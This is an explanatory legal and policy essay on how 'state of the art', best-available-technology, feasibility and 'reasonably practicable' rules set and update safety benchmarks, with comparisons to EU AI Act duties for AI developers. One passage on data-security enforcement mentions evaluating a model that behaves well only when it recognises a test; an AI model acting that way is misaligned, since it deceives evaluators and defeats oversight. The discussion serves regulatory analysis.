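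Suppose a vendor releases software that removes names from medical records far more reliably than older tools. Under the GDPR, a hospital that shares records for research has to know that such tools exist, compare them with its own, and either adopt one or be able to justify keeping its current method, even if no regulator has listed the software. The obligation to reconsider arises automatically, but whether the hospital must buy the software depends on the risk, the price and how well its current method works.

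### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase, but more strongly for some developers than for others. Its longest list of requirements applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. Article 8 requires systems to comply with them in light of their intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which keeps those words after that year's amendments.

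The words "generally acknowledged" seem to lower the standard towards the lowest Kalkar rung, where a method becomes binding once most practitioners accept it. The European Commission's *Article 8* page paraphrases them as "the latest developments in AI technology", which would be much more demanding, but the Commission warns that its summaries have no legal force. Medical device law uses the same expression. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, equates it with what the field currently accepts as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. The AI Act does not adopt that definition, but a court looking for one would probably start there.

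On the lower reading, a new technique affects these developers gradually. Article 9 requires a risk management process that is regularly reviewed and updated throughout the system's life. A company that sells recruitment software would have to consider a better test for discrimination at its next review, but could decline to adopt it while specialists still disputed its merits. Once specialists broadly accepted the test, the company would need a good reason not to use it. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art, but within limits set by both proportionality and precaution.

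### The most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. "Standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, because a protocol takes time to standardise and researchers may have found a better one by then.

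The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they comply, while those who don't must convince the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

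That chapter sets a higher standard than Article 8. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which puts it near the top of the Kalkar ladder. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations. Each must also write a state-of-the-art framework for assessing and controlling severe risks, and reassess it at least every 12 months while its models are on the market. The wording for safeguards is softer. They must be "appropriate", which includes withstanding attempts to get round them, and together they must keep the systemic risk at a level the developer can justify as acceptable.

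As a result, a better evaluation binds a signatory more directly than a better safeguard. If researchers discover a way of prompting models that reveals dangerous skills earlier tests missed, a signatory that keeps using the earlier tests is no longer at the forefront. The chapter also treats a material improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason to revise a model report that the signatory has already given to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. If the new test shows that the risk is higher than the signatory thought, the signatory has to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model.

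A better filter has no such effect by itself, because a developer whose present filter already keeps the risk acceptable can continue to use it, even if a rival's works twice as well. In negligence terms, the chapter responds quickly when developers become better able to foresee harm and more slowly when they become better able to prevent it. Of the provisions discussed here, the commitment on evaluations comes closest to raising the standard automatically, because no committee or official has to approve a new method first. The signatory initially judges what counts as state of the art, and the AI Office can dispute that judgement.

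### When these duties apply

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rules for high-risk systems apply later. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for most of them and, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* records, 2 August 2027 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law came into force on 27 July. Companies can prepare for Article 8, but regulators cannot yet enforce it.

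### How standards can hold the benchmark still

The Commission proposed the postponement largely because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. These carry more weight in EU law than standards do in American courts, which treat them as one piece of evidence among many. Under Article 40, if a system conforms to a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request. The "presumption of conformity" starts when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Article 55 gives developers of the most capable models the same benefit if a standard for them appears.

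The presumption of conformity gives companies certainty, but it can also let them keep using outdated techniques. Suppose a standard published in 2027 prescribes a certain robustness test, and researchers show in 2028 that another test catches twice as many failures. A company that still runs the 2027 test keeps the presumption. Withdrawing the presumption requires the standards body to revise the document and the Commission to publish the new reference, or a member state or the European Parliament to object formally to the old one. European standards bodies normally review their standards at least every five years. In the meantime, Article 8's reference to the state of the art would have little practical effect on companies that follow the standard.

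The presumption doesn't extend to hazards the standard leaves out, and a regulator can rebut it with evidence that a particular system fails the Act's requirements. Drafters can also avoid much of the problem by writing a standard that sets out how companies should choose and update their tests, instead of naming a specific test. Such a standard would be harder to audit and would give companies less of the certainty that attracts them to standards.

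The GDPR gives standards less power. Under Article 32, adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme is only "an element" in demonstrating compliance, so a regulator can still ask whether the code is out of date. Schmitz also worries about standards that an industry drafts for itself. In Germany, associations of critical-infrastructure operators may propose security standards for their own sectors, which the national authority then approves. An association has an interest in winning approval for its members' existing practices, which may fall short of the state of the art.

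### Is the phrase too vague to obey?

Critics of these clauses complain that a firm cannot tell from the text what it has to do. The regional court in the Kalkar case had a similar concern. The Federal Constitutional Court preferred this uncertainty to the alternatives, an impractical rule or no rule at all. But it conceded that the state of the art is harder for courts and agencies to establish than majority opinion. According to Schmitz, whoever applies the test has to enter into technicians' disputes.

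Defenders answer that courts and regulators have coped with such clauses for decades. In October 2020, for example, the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million over its data security. Attackers had got into the airline's systems in June 2018 and taken personal and payment details from more than 400,000 customers. The airline learned of it more than two months later, from someone outside the company. Article 32 does not specify how staff and contractors should log in, but the regulator identified several measures the airline should have taken, such as limiting access to its applications, simulating attacks on its own systems and protecting accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It found that none of these measures would have involved excessive cost or technical barriers, and that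 some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline was already using.

So a regulator can turn the open wording of Article 32 into specific findings about techniques, availability and cost, but the British Airways case was fairly easy. Multi-factor authentication was widely accepted good practice by 2018, so the airline would probably have failed even the least demanding standard, and the regulator didn't have to work out which techniques were the most advanced. An AI company that released a powerful model without any adversarial testing would be just as easy to judge. Deciding which of several rival evaluations best detects a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be much harder, because experts disagree. The record in data security supports using these clauses against companies that lag behind accepted practice, but provides much less evidence about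 whether an official could enforce the forefront standard that the Code of Practice describes.

This uncertainty mainly affects firms that do more than the minimum but less than the leaders. They can reduce it by keeping records. The European Data Protection Board expects an organisation to be able to show that its measures work, either with performance figures, such as false positive and false negative rates, or by giving reasons for its assessment. An AI developer that recorded which evaluations it considered, and why it rejected the newest, would at least give a regulator something specific to examine.

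## How do best-available-technology rules set and update the benchmark?

A "state of the art" clause leaves each firm to work out what current techniques require of it and to defend its answer if a regulator disagrees. Under a best-available-technology (BAT) rule, the regulator studies a whole industry, identifies the techniques that perform best at an affordable cost, and publishes the performance they achieve, usually as a number that every plant has to match. Firms then know what standard they must meet, but the number stays the same until the regulator changes it.

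Most BAT rules deal with pollution. Morag-Levine (2024), in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards*, traces one European tradition to the nineteenth-century German norm of *Stand der Technik*, the phrase on the middle rung of the Kalkar ladder. Britain preferred "best practicable means", which varied with local conditions. The first chief inspector of Britain's alkali works asked in 1872 why the law should treat a manufacturer in a deserted district like one in a crowded street. The German approach requires every plant to make feasible cuts, without anyone first having to prove that its emissions cause harm. That has some appeal for AI, where regulators rarely have good estimates of harm.

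### The Clean Water Act's tiers

In 1972 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on the waste that factories discharge into rivers, lakes and coastal waters. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency sets these limits industry by industry. It collects information on an industry's processes, discharges, treatment methods and finances, then chooses a model technology and derives the limits from that technology's performance.

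How good the model technology has to be depends on the tier. For the basic tier, "best practicable control technology currently available", EPA normally averages the performance of the industry's better plants and compares the total cost with the pollution removed. If the whole industry performs badly, EPA can require more than any plant currently achieves. "Best available technology economically achievable" is stricter and applies to toxic pollutants, among others. EPA must still consider cost, mainly to decide whether the industry can afford the limits, but it need not show that the benefits justify the cost. A separate tier for conventional pollutants such as grease adds a test of whether the cost is reasonable. New plants have to match the "best available demonstrated control technology", which is usually the strictest tier because firms can design the controls in from the start.

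A technology can be "available" without being common. American courts have let EPA base BAT limits on the single best plant in an industry, and even on a process that no plant in the industry uses yet, if the evidence shows that it would work there. EPA judges affordability for the industry as a whole, so a limit can stand even if a few weak plants close. A plant that differs fundamentally from those EPA studied can ask for its own limits, but higher cost alone is not enough. A plant does not have to install the technology EPA used to set the limits if it can meet them another way.

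Congress wanted these limits to keep up with technology, so it required EPA to review them every year and revise them if appropriate. In practice, they have often lagged. Reed (1983), in *New BAT Standards*, found that EPA's long-overdue BAT limits for toxic pollutants were often the same as the basic-tier limits, and that the agency had rejected potentially more effective technologies. He added that some of the basic limits were based on fairly advanced techniques. In May 2009, EPA's *Industrial Regulations* still listed the limits for rubber, soap and sugar factories under 1974.

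The same list dated the limits for steam-electric power plants to 1982. EPA overhauled them in 2015, but for some kinds of wastewater it again chose settling ponds, as it had in 1982. A federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule in 2019 because EPA's own evidence showed that ponds did little to remove dissolved toxic metals. Courts can therefore stop an agency from calling an obsolete technique the best available, but this ruling came 37 years after the 1982 limits.

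### A floor set by the leading plants

Until 1990, EPA regulated hazardous air pollutants by assessing the danger of each one. It set standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Congress then listed more than a hundred substances in the Clean Air Act itself and told EPA to base the limits on technology.

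Section 112 of the Clean Air Act requires "the maximum degree of reduction" in emissions that EPA considers achievable, taking cost, energy use and side effects into account. Whatever EPA considers achievable, the standard for existing plants cannot be looser than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of those for which EPA has data. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

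Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the best six emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. The floor is 4 grams for existing plants and 2 grams for new ones. (In practice, EPA adds an allowance for normal variation in each plant's emissions.) EPA can't loosen either figure because of cost, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). It considers cost only if it wants to set a stricter limit, such as 3 grams for existing plants, and then it does so for the category as a whole.

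A single plant can therefore set the standard for new plants but not for existing ones, and both standards must be based on plants in operation. When EPA calculates the average for existing plants, it leaves out those that have only recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate", a strict benchmark from another part of the Act. The exclusion covers plants that first reached that rate within 18 months before EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues the final version, whichever is later. If the 2-gram plant had first reached that rate last year, EPA would replace it in the average with a seventh plant at 7 grams. The floor for existing plants would then loosen to about 4.8 grams, while new plants would still have to match 2.

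Existing plants get up to three years to comply, and sometimes a fourth. EPA (2015) stresses that the programme sets emission levels and leaves the choice of equipment to industry. EPA may prescribe equipment or working practices only where it cannot feasibly set or enforce an emission limit, for example because measuring the emissions is impracticable. Even then, EPA must accept any alternative that the plant's owner shows to work at least as well.

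Far fewer than 30 companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator using this formula would average the best five. Those five might make up most of the industry, which would put the floor close to ordinary practice. The rule for new plants would be much more demanding if applied to new models, because one unusually careful developer could set the floor for everyone's next release.

Standards set by this formula do not update automatically. EPA has to review each one at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", considering developments in practices, processes and control technologies. The D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that the Act does not require EPA to recalculate the 12 percent average at each review, which would tighten the standard more or less automatically as the leading plants improved. In a separate review, due once, eight years after the first standard, EPA considers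 whether the remaining emissions leave "an ample margin of safety" for public health.

Coke ovens show how slowly the benchmark can be updated. They bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, in long rows called batteries, and they leak carcinogenic gases. Congress wrote minimum requirements for them into the 1990 law. Leaks were allowed from no more than 8 percent of a battery's doors, 1 percent of its lids and 5 percent of its offtakes, the pipes that carry gas away. Workers loading an oven could release visible emissions for no more than 16 seconds. Congress gave EPA until the end of 1992 to issue the regulations and operators of existing ovens until the end of 1995 to comply. EPA issued the regulations in October 1993. The eight-year timetable might have produced revisions by 2001 and 2009, but EPA didn't tighten the regulations until April 2005 and July 2024.

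The president can also exempt a plant for two years at a time after finding that the necessary technology is not available and that the exemption serves national security. President Trump used this power in November 2025 to give coke plants two more years to meet the 2024 requirements.

Officials can disagree about what is available even when they are looking at much the same technology. In 2024, under a different section of the Clean Air Act, EPA set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Many of the limits depended on capturing the gas and storing it underground. EPA repealed most of them on 14 September 2026. One reason EPA (2026) gives is that the technology is not available at the scale and pace the limits required. A new administration had lowered the benchmark, so power plants had no new obligation to catch up with the best technique.

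### Europe's reference documents

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), known as the Industrial Emissions Directive and substantially revised in 2024, covers large industrial plants and intensive pig and poultry farms. It treats a technique as "available" if it has been developed on a scale that allows the relevant industry to use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages. The technique need not already be in use in Europe, as long as operators can reasonably obtain it. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so one plant running at industrial scale might be enough, but a promising laboratory experiment would not.

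The European Commission first organises an exchange of information between national governments, the industry, environmental groups and the European Chemicals Agency. They compare what plants emit, which techniques the plants use and whether those techniques are economically viable. Each exchange may last up to four years. The Commission then drafts a reference document, and a forum of governments, industry and environmental groups gives its opinion. The central part of the document, the "BAT conclusions", becomes binding when the Commission adopts it with the approval of a committee of member states.

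BAT conclusions usually give a range of emission levels, because the same technique performs differently in different plants. National authorities write a limit into each plant's permit that keeps its emissions within the range. Before the revision, many authorities chose the loosest end. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), this discouraged leading firms from installing more effective techniques. Authorities must now set the strictest limit that each plant can achieve, and the operator must assess whether the plant can reach the strict end of the range. Authorities still may not prescribe a particular technique.

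The standards for coal-fired power stations were set and updated under the older version of the directive. The first reference document for large combustion plants dates from 2006, and the Commission began to review it in 2011. In July 2017 it adopted binding conclusions. For the largest plants burning pulverised coal, these allowed yearly average sulphur dioxide emissions of 10 to 130 milligrams per cubic metre from existing plants and 10 to 75 from new ones. Existing plants had until August 2021 to comply, ten years after the review began. An EU court annulled the conclusions in January 2021 because the member states had voted under the wrong majority rule, but it left them in force for up to a year. The European Commission (2021) adopted a replacement that November.

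Foundries waited longer for an update, until the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/2974* (2024) revised a reference document from 2005. The news site Energetski portal reports that the new conclusions affect around 1,000 foundries and 25 forges. New plants had to comply immediately, while existing plants had four years.

After the Commission publishes conclusions for a plant's main activity, the authority generally has four years to update the permit and make sure that the plant complies. The revised directive sets a goal of a new review every eight years. Even on schedule, a technique that emerges just after one review may not be included in the conclusions for eight years, and existing plants may then have four more years to match it. A comparable AI standard adopted eight years ago would date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

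Authorities can act sooner by setting stricter limits than the conclusions support. If no conclusions cover a plant, they must update its permit when developments in technique allow a significant cut in emissions. This requirement comes closer to an automatic rise in the benchmark, although an official still has to notice the development and reopen the permit.

Europe considers cost at two levels. A technique counts as "available" only if the industry can afford it. An authority can then let an individual plant exceed the range, but only if the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The owner's weak finances are not a valid reason. The authority has to record its reasons in the permit, make sure the plant causes no significant pollution, and reconsider the exception at least every four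 years. A similar exception for AI might help a developer whose model serves only a few vetted laboratories, but it would not help one that was simply short of money.

### The case against BAT, and its defenders

Two American law professors, Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart, published the best-known attack on these rules in 1985. Restating it three years later, Ackerman and Stewart, in *Reforming Environmental Law*, accept that BAT rules can spread established techniques through an industry. But they think the rules give firms little reason to invent better ones and may even discourage it. A plant that meets its limit gains nothing by polluting less. New plants also face stricter limits and long approval procedures, while old ones often escape with looser requirements, so a firm may prefer to keep a dirty plant running. (In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to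 hold back smog controls, an extreme version of the same worry.)

Ackerman and Stewart also object that BAT rules ignore how much benefit the money buys. Under the Clean Water Act, similar factories have to meet the same limits whether they discharge into an ocean, where the waste may do little damage, or into a pristine river. They cite twelve studies of air pollution control. In seven, traditional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way of reaching the same goal. In four it cost about 75 percent more, and in one 7 percent more. They argue that lawmakers get caught up in technical disputes about what is available and never ask the public the important question, "How much is enough?"

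Ackerman and Stewart would have the government decide how much pollution to allow in total, auction permits for that amount and let firms trade them. A firm that found a cheap way to cut its emissions could sell its spare permits. Three-quarters of American refiners traded lead rights under a similar scheme when EPA phased lead out of petrol, and Ackerman and Stewart expected this to save hundreds of millions of dollars compared with uniform limits.

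The study that found a gap of only 7 percent is especially relevant to AI. It covered Los Angeles, where the air quality goal was so demanding that nearly every source had to cut as much as it economically could. Trading saves money by letting some firms do less while others do more, so it saves little when everyone has to do nearly everything possible. If society wanted AI developers to take every feasible precaution against a catastrophe, uniform rules would waste less than they do for ordinary pollution. Trading also needs something that people can count. A gram of lead from one refinery can stand in for a gram from another, but nobody can measure a model's contribution to the risk of a biological attack precisely enough to sell it. (Ackerman and Stewart did suggest tradeable "risk rights" for toxic chemicals.)

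Some BAT provisions allow regulators to compare costs with benefits. The Clean Water Act requires power plants to use the "best technology available" to limit environmental damage from their cooling-water intakes. In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the US Supreme Court let EPA compare costs with benefits when applying that requirement. A FindLaw commentary criticised the majority for seeming to treat such provisions as permission for lax rules, and argued that best-practice standards can be stricter and more effective if agencies apply them properly.

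In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, Wagner gives the main defence of these rules, arguing that they are easier to issue and enforce than the alternatives, treat firms even-handedly and adapt well to new circumstances. An agency only has to learn what current techniques can do, which is much easier than tracing each plant's emissions to particular illnesses. An inspector can then compare a plant's measured emissions with a numerical limit. Wagner also thinks firms have a moral obligation to do their best when public health is at stake. As Morag-Levine quotes her, the rules often leave a firm no room to argue that "the best may not be necessary under the circumstances".

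The regulation of hazardous air pollutants supports Wagner's point about speed. EPA regulated seven substances in twenty years, then issued 96 technology-based standards covering 174 types of source by 2004, four years later than Congress had wanted. The coke-oven rules suggest that updating standards is harder than issuing them, perhaps because the agency no longer faces embarrassment over a backlog of unregulated industries. Clear limits also still need enforcement. Ackerman and Stewart cite federal auditors who examined 921 major air polluters that were officially in compliance and found 200 of them violating their permit conditions.

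Wagner disputes the claim that BAT rules freeze technology, and argues that they can reward firms for pioneering new techniques. For example, a company that sells pollution controls gains customers if regulators base a limit on its product. Ashford, Ayers and Stone are also more optimistic than Ackerman and Stewart in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (1985), which distinguishes innovation from diffusion, the spread of existing techniques. Casper and Mindermann's complaint that AI developers lag behind what researchers already know is about diffusion, which even the critics concede BAT rules are good at promoting. But if existing techniques cannot make advanced AI safe enough, spreading them faster won't solve the problem, and any loss of innovation would be harmful.

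### How to keep the benchmark moving

One remedy is to regulate results instead of methods. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours markets, distinguishes performance standards, which firms can meet however they like, from design standards, which prescribe the method. It argues that design standards often discourage or even outlaw new approaches. American and European BAT rules already rely mainly on performance standards, but these only partly solve the problem. A firm that tries an unfamiliar method risks missing the limit and paying a fine, while the regulator's model technology has a track record.

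A second remedy is to let firms experiment. The Industrial Emissions Directive does not apply to research or to the testing of new products and processes. Since the 2024 revision, authorities can also let a working plant exceed its limits for up to 30 months, rather than nine, while it tests an emerging technique. A plant that adopts an emerging technique can get six years instead of four to comply with new conclusions, and one that rebuilds its whole process can get eight. The EU has also set up a centre to assess how mature and effective emerging techniques are, so that reviewers hear about them earlier. The American law on hazardous air pollutants rewarded early action by allowing existing plants six extra years to meet a standard if they had cut their emissions by at least 90 percent before EPA proposed it.

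An AI regulator could similarly let a developer replace a required safeguard with an experimental one for a limited time, but the risks might be harder to contain. A factory that tests a new scrubber releases a known pollutant in measurable quantities, whereas a developer might not discover that an experimental filter had failed until somebody had misused the model.

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy-efficiency targets for products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials find the most efficient product on the market in each category, allow for the progress they expect, and set a target that usually falls due three to ten years later. Each manufacturer's products must meet the target on average, weighted by sales, so it can keep selling some less efficient models if better ones make up for them. Officials can disregard niche products and those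 that depend on unusual technology, so that targets aren't based on one exotic model that others can't match.

A single product can therefore set the benchmark, as a single plant can for new plants under the Clean Air Act, but the whole industry gets several years' notice. Manufacturers have a reason to keep improving, since a company that already makes the best product has a head start on the next target. The ministry relies heavily on publicity. If a company misses a target, the ministry first makes recommendations, and can then name the company publicly and order it to improve.

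By the Japanese government's figures, refrigerators became 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the roughly 30 percent officials had expected, and air conditioners improved by 68 percent between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than expected. These figures don't show how much efficiency would have improved without the rules, and the large overshoot for refrigerators suggests that their target was too easy. The refrigerator figure may also overstate the real savings, because the test used until 2006 gave much lower electricity consumption than households experienced, which led Japan to replace it.

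## How do feasibility and "reasonably practicable" rules count cost?

A feasibility rule requires an industry to keep reducing a harm until further reductions become technically or economically impossible, whereas a best-available-technology rule bases its benchmark on what the leading plants already achieve. The main American example of a feasibility rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to a toxic substance, the Act requires it to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers material damage to their health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. Congress did not define "feasible", so the courts had to do so in cases about benzene, cotton dust and lead.

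### Proving a significant risk

Benzene, found in petrol and many solvents, can cause leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had very little evidence of leukaemia at 10 or below. Its general policy for substances that cause cancer was to assume that no level of exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The level of protection then depended on technology alone, so if better ventilation had made 0.5 parts per million feasible, OSHA would have had grounds to require it without learning anything new about the danger.

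The US Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Before OSHA considers what is feasible, it has to show that the existing exposure more likely than not presents a "significant risk" to health. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA can choose where to draw the line between those extremes, and it doesn't need an exact probability or scientific certainty. But it has to make a finding of significant risk, which it had not tried to do for benzene, the chemical at issue in the case.

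The cost of the benzene rule helps explain the Court's concern. By OSHA's own figures, employers would have had to invest about $266 million in equipment to reduce benzene exposure for only 35,000 workers. Oil refineries that produced benzene would have had to invest about $82,000 for each worker protected. An industry witness calculated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that figure but offered no estimate of its own. Stevens pointed out that workplaces used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, so the same policy could impose enormous costs for little benefit.

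The need to prove a significant risk can leave workers exposed to a hazard that experts already suspect. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, the medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical surveillance. OSHA still declined to lower the exposure limit because it did not have enough evidence of a significant risk. Stevens had suggested that an agency in this position can require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit, then use the results to justify a stricter one. An AI regulator could similarly require evaluations first and use the results to build a case for expensive safeguards.

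### "Capable of being done"

The danger was much easier to prove for cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that can leave textile workers permanently short of breath. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about one in twelve, had the most disabling form. OSHA set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air for yarn-making, while the industry proposed 500. OSHA expected 13 percent of yarn workers to develop at least mild byssinosis under its own limit and 25 percent under the industry's. The industry argued that OSHA also had to show that the benefits of the stricter limit bore a reasonable relationship to its costs.

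Justice Brennan (1981), in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, rejected that argument for the majority. Dictionaries define "feasible" as "capable of being done", and he concluded that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it chose the word. Congress had put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. If cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and feasibility analysis supported 500, OSHA would have to choose 500.

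Feasibility also kept OSHA from setting stricter limits. OSHA refused a union's request for a limit of 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technical ability to meet it. It allowed 750 micrograms in weaving, where it thought dust controls might not work even with massive spending.

OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million. It accepted that some marginal employers might close, but found no threat to the industry as a whole. Its consultants had reached the same conclusion about a stricter proposal that they expected to cost $2.7 billion. Mill owners attacked the estimates as unreliable, but they had refused to give OSHA more of their own data. The Court let the agency rely on the best evidence it could get. AI developers likewise hold most of the information about what their safeguards cost. A court that struck down a rule because of gaps in the regulator's figures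 would reward companies for withholding that information.

### Technology that nobody uses yet

*United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about lead exposure, concerned how far beyond current practice OSHA's requirements could go. The agency had cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Lead smelters had tolerated high levels for years, handing out respirators instead of installing basic controls such as exhaust ventilation. OSHA gave the primary smelters, which extract lead from ore, three years to reach 100 micrograms and ten years to reach 50. It based part of its case on a new wet process for extracting lead that existed only in the laboratory. OSHA thought that a pilot plant could be ready within four years and that the industry could adopt the process within ten.

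A federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule and called the Act "technology-forcing" in its opinion, which Justia reproduces. OSHA may impose a limit that only the most advanced plants have met, even if they met it only in some operations some of the time. It may also impose a limit that no plant has met, if it has substantial evidence that companies "acting vigorously and in good faith" can develop the technology.

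The court set a separate test for each kind of feasibility. For technical feasibility, OSHA has to show a "reasonable possibility" that a typical company could develop and install controls that keep exposure within the limit in most of its operations. OSHA doesn't have to identify the one method that will work, but someone must at least have conceived of methods that are likely to work. For economic feasibility, OSHA has to reasonably estimate the costs and show that they probably "will not threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". A standard can pass this test even if some firms fail, especially firms that lagged behind their competitors in protecting workers. The court also expected OSHA to show that new equipment would significantly reduce exposure even if it missed the limit, so that firms would not waste money on it.

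Once a rule is upheld in this way, firms are presumed able to comply, and a firm that disagrees has to prove otherwise. It can ask for a temporary exemption of up to three years, including renewals. If OSHA cites it, it can argue that the limit has proved impossible to meet in a particular operation or across the whole industry, but its workers wear respirators in the meantime.

These arrangements make it easier to justify requiring an unproven technique. The California Supreme Court refused to let patients sue Gilead for being slow to develop an untested drug, partly because nobody could say when such a duty began. OSHA, by contrast, announces a duty years in advance, applies it to every competitor, and can relax it if the technology isn't ready in time. A legislature could similarly give AI developers five years to reach a level of reliability that no current method achieves. It would need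 a fallback in case the research failed, as OSHA has with respirators, perhaps restricting access to the models concerned.

A feasibility rule can force an industry to improve once, but it doesn't automatically become stricter as technology improves. OSHA must prove significant risk and feasibility again each time it wants a stricter limit, and it can spend years defending the last one. The court in the lead case told OSHA to reconsider its feasibility findings for a number of industries, and six of them were still contesting the new findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) ruled more than a decade later. When California cut its lead limit to 10 micrograms in January 2025, the federal limit was still 50.

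### Gross disproportion

British law weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit, but favours safety. In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a collapse in a mine roadway had killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by a legal advice charity, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

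Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice the precaution would require in money, time or trouble, and may leave the precaution out if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

The phrase now appears throughout British health and safety law, where specialists usually speak of reducing a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the main regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

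The Hand formula lets a firm skip a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent, but the British test usually doesn't. In the same symbols, the British test requires the precaution unless B > k × ΔP × L, where k is greater than one and represents the bias towards safety. No court has said how large k should be, and HSE has no formula for it but believes it should grow with the risk. A larger risk therefore increases the required spending both by making the precaution more valuable and by raising k. HSE also thinks a firm should give extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

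Inspectors do have some rules of thumb. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started with figures from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. A precaution for workers could cost up to three times its benefits before the cost became grossly disproportionate. For the public, the multiple was two for low risks and ten for high ones.

The costs that count are those of installing, running and maintaining the precaution, plus any productivity the firm loses as a direct result, minus whatever the firm saves. HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignore whether a particular firm can afford it. Under American feasibility rules, a firm also isn't excused merely because it is poor, but the health of the industry as a whole is central. In Britain an industry's profits don't enter the comparison at all, so an employer can refuse a grossly disproportionate precaution but not a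 proportionate one, whether its industry is rich or struggling.

The two systems also place the burden of proof differently. In the United States, OSHA has to establish a significant risk and a feasible remedy before firms have to act. In Britain, a firm must take a precaution unless it shows that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Even in a criminal prosecution, the defendant has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

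### Good practice and industry leaders

Most British firms never calculate any of this. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) tells inspectors to start from "good practice", meaning measures that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in the relevant circumstances. These may come from official codes, technical standards or well-established industry habits. A firm that wants to use another method has to show that it controls the risk at least as well. Good practice is only a minimum, though. Where an accident could harm many people, a firm has to look for further ways to reduce the risk and adopt any that are reasonably practicable.

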